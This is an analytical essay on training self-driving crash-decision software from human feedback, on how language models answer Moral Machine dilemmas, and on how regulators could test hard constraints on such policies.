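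### A reward learned from two raters

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, trained a driving policy directly. Their software takes over when braking cannot prevent a collision and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method also used to train chatbots. People compare pairs of manoeuvres, a reward model learns to predict their answers, and the policy learns by trial and error to earn a high reward from that model.

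The reward model gives each manoeuvre a score. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a rater prefers the first manoeuvre is 1/(1 + e^−*d*), where *d* is the first score minus the second. Sütfeld and colleagues fitted the same curve to choices in virtual reality. If the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, the probability is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the raters' answers.

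The policy's total reward is 0.3 times a basic safety reward plus 0.7 times the learned score. The software limits the learned score to between −3 and 3, so the raters' opinions can change the total by at most 2.1 points in either direction. An optional penalty, off by default, subtracts 100 points for swerving into a pedestrian, which would far outweigh the raters' opinions. Mbrice and colleagues report no results with the penalty on.

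They call this penalty Kantian, on the grounds that it stops the vehicle from using pedestrians as a means. But swerving into a bystander does not use her as a means by the test Thomson considered, so the penalty is closer to a rule against doing harm. It also doesn't distinguish between the road and the pavement, so it would favour hitting five people straight ahead over one person beside them, even if all six had walked into the road together.

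### What the 42.5% means

The experiment used 200 scenarios, each described by 40 numbers such as the vehicle's speed and the pedestrians in each direction. Mbrice and colleagues trained the policy on 160 scenarios and tested it on the other 40, counting a choice as correct if it hit the fewest pedestrians. The policy chose correctly in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). It never swerved left, although always swerving left would have been correct in half of the 200 scenarios.

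Without human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. That cannot be a share of the 40 test scenarios, because 36 correct answers would be 90% and 37 would be 92.5%, so it is not strictly comparable with the figure for training with feedback. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the feedback lowered accuracy.

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters often rewarded self-sacrifice, or doing nothing, over minimising casualties, and that the policy learned this faithfully. This explanation doesn't fit part of the result. People who dislike swerving at pedestrians should dislike it equally on both sides, yet the policy swerved right. And since the labels count only pedestrians, a vehicle that sacrificed its passenger to spare pedestrians should usually have matched the labels. In one chart caption, Mbrice and colleagues give a more ordinary explanation, that the reward model had overfitted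 to noise in the raters' answers. Both explanations may be partly true.

Mbrice and colleagues also trained a Kantian version, for which the correct answer was always to stay on course. The policy learned this reliably, but a program that ignored the pedestrians would have done just as well. They accept that this result shows only that the training process is stable.

The researchers present their main result as a gap between the principles people state and the choices they reward. But the researchers wrote the casualty-minimising rule themselves, and nobody established that the raters believed in it. To measure such a gap, researchers have to ask the same people for both their principles and their choices. The Moral Machine came closer, because responses about status differed between its dilemmas and its sliders. Training a vehicle on the dilemma responses would teach it to rank people by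 status, whereas training it on the slider responses mostly would not.

Two raters are also too few to show how common a view is. Both came from a college population and had no training in ethics. Even if both consistently preferred self-sacrifice, most people might not share that view. If only 22% of people held it, two people picked at random would both hold it about 5% of the time.

A developer can instead train software on a stated principle. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the language model GPT-4o on calculated solutions to economic games such as the prisoner's dilemma. One version maximised its own payoff, and the other also gave weight to a Kantian concern with acting as everyone should. In crash dilemmas like those in the American surveys, both versions favoured saving more lives.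 The self-interested version became less willing to buy a car programmed to do this when family members were at risk, but the Kantian one did not. Training on games therefore affected the models' answers about crashes. But the result also depends on who translates the principle into data, since this Kantian model saves the larger group, whereas Mbrice and colleagues' Kantian policy never leaves its course.

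### Language models and crash dilemmas

Some developers are exploring the use of language models in vehicle software. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) reports how 52 language models responded to Moral Machine dilemmas. Many favoured people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as humans do, but more often. Versions of GPT-4 made these choices more than 95% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for people. Newer versions were not reliably closer to human answers. One release of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers in about 85% of choices, and a later release favoured pedestrians about as strongly.

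Larger language models tend to match human preferences more closely. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto compared 75 configurations and found that a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance from human preferences by about 21%. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to human preferences, and the difference was greater among smaller models.

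Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found a flaw in an earlier study by Takemoto, whose method both of these papers follow. When the study compared passengers with pedestrians, each group kept the same label, "Case 1" or "Case 2", throughout. A model that tended to choose one label would therefore appear to favor passengers or pedestrians, and this could explain some of Gemini's reversal.

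Oh and Demberg corrected the imbalance and presented each dilemma in 16 forms with the same meaning, for instance by swapping the options or replacing "Case 1" with "(A)". Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent of the four models in this test, gave the same answer to all 16 forms in only 12.6% of dilemmas. On average, rewording changed 16% of its answers when the groups differed only in species, 22% when they differed only in number, 59% when they differed only in age, and 70% when they differed only in sex. Its most stable preferences were therefore for saving humans and saving more lives, which people also tend to keep when they can choose equal treatment.

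Those models are now old, but newer ones have a similar problem with other moral choices. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked GPT-5.2 and four other models which of two moral violations was worse. Reversing the order of the two changed the ranking, or whether there was a consistent ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When the researchers averaged all the answers, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, but for three of these it matched none of the rankings from the separate sets of questions. The models answered without reasoning first, which may have made them less consistent. The result is still a reason to be cautious about the crash studies, because a model can match people's average preferences but choose differently from them in most individual dilemmas.

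Models also differ from one another. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, GPT-4o recommended diverting the trolley in 41.5% of 1,000 requests and o1-mini in 99.2%. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT and Claude each gave utilitarian answers to some dilemmas and deontological answers to others.

Most of these tests used written descriptions, but a vehicle has to work from its sensors. According to *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models that receive images become less sensitive to numbers and less bound by moral constraints. Models in *Act or Escalate?* (2026) could pass a decision to a human, and did so in 68% to 100% of Moral Machine dilemmas. Deferring is sensible when there is time, but a car half a second from a crash cannot wait for a human to decide.

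### Prohibitions around a learned preference

*Goodness behind a wheel* notes that some researchers want to combine laypeople's intuitions with expert judgment. Noothigattu and colleagues suggested doing so by applying any agreed legal or ethical principles first and using the vote only where those principles leave the choice open.

This works well for a ban on a manoeuvre, provided the ban operates while the vehicle is driving. A penalty during training is weaker. It discourages the policy from swerving into pedestrians in the training scenarios, but the finished policy contains no rule against doing so and might still do it in an unfamiliar situation. Mbrice and colleagues used a stronger method for another purpose. Their software prevents the policy from selecting braking or accelerating, whatever it has learned. A developer could impose the same kind of hard constraint on swerves towards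 people on the pavement, though it would fail if the vehicle did not detect the person.

A ban on using personal characteristics is harder to enforce, because it forbids a reason for choosing a path rather than the path itself. If the raters favour children, deleting age from the inputs is not enough, because training will strengthen the system's reliance on proxies such as height or gait. Showing the raters identical figures would be safer, because their answers could not then depend on age.

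Removing the preference from a trained network looks less promising. Goel and colleagues propose such targeted corrections, but when they disabled 45 neurons they had linked to their network's moral scoring, its agreement with those scores fell only from 92.1% to 90.8%. Most of the scoring must therefore depend on other parts of the network.

To test whether a manoeuvre is blocked, an approval authority could replace the learned component with a dummy that always gives that manoeuvre the best score. If the vehicle still does not perform it, the prohibition does not depend on what the component has learned.

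The authority could test whether the software uses age by simulating 20,000 pairs of scenes that are identical except that a child replaces an adult, and counting how often the vehicle's choice changes. If the choice never changes, the true rate of change in scenes of that kind is probably below 1 in 6,000. Counting changes is better than measuring an average effect, because software that favoured children in half of the scenes and adults in the other half could have an average effect of zero.

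A third check is to mirror each scene, including the traffic rules, and see whether the choice switches sides. The policy that never swerved left would have failed this check. The authority would have to repeat the age and mirror tests after every update, since retraining can change a learned preference even if no one edits a rule.
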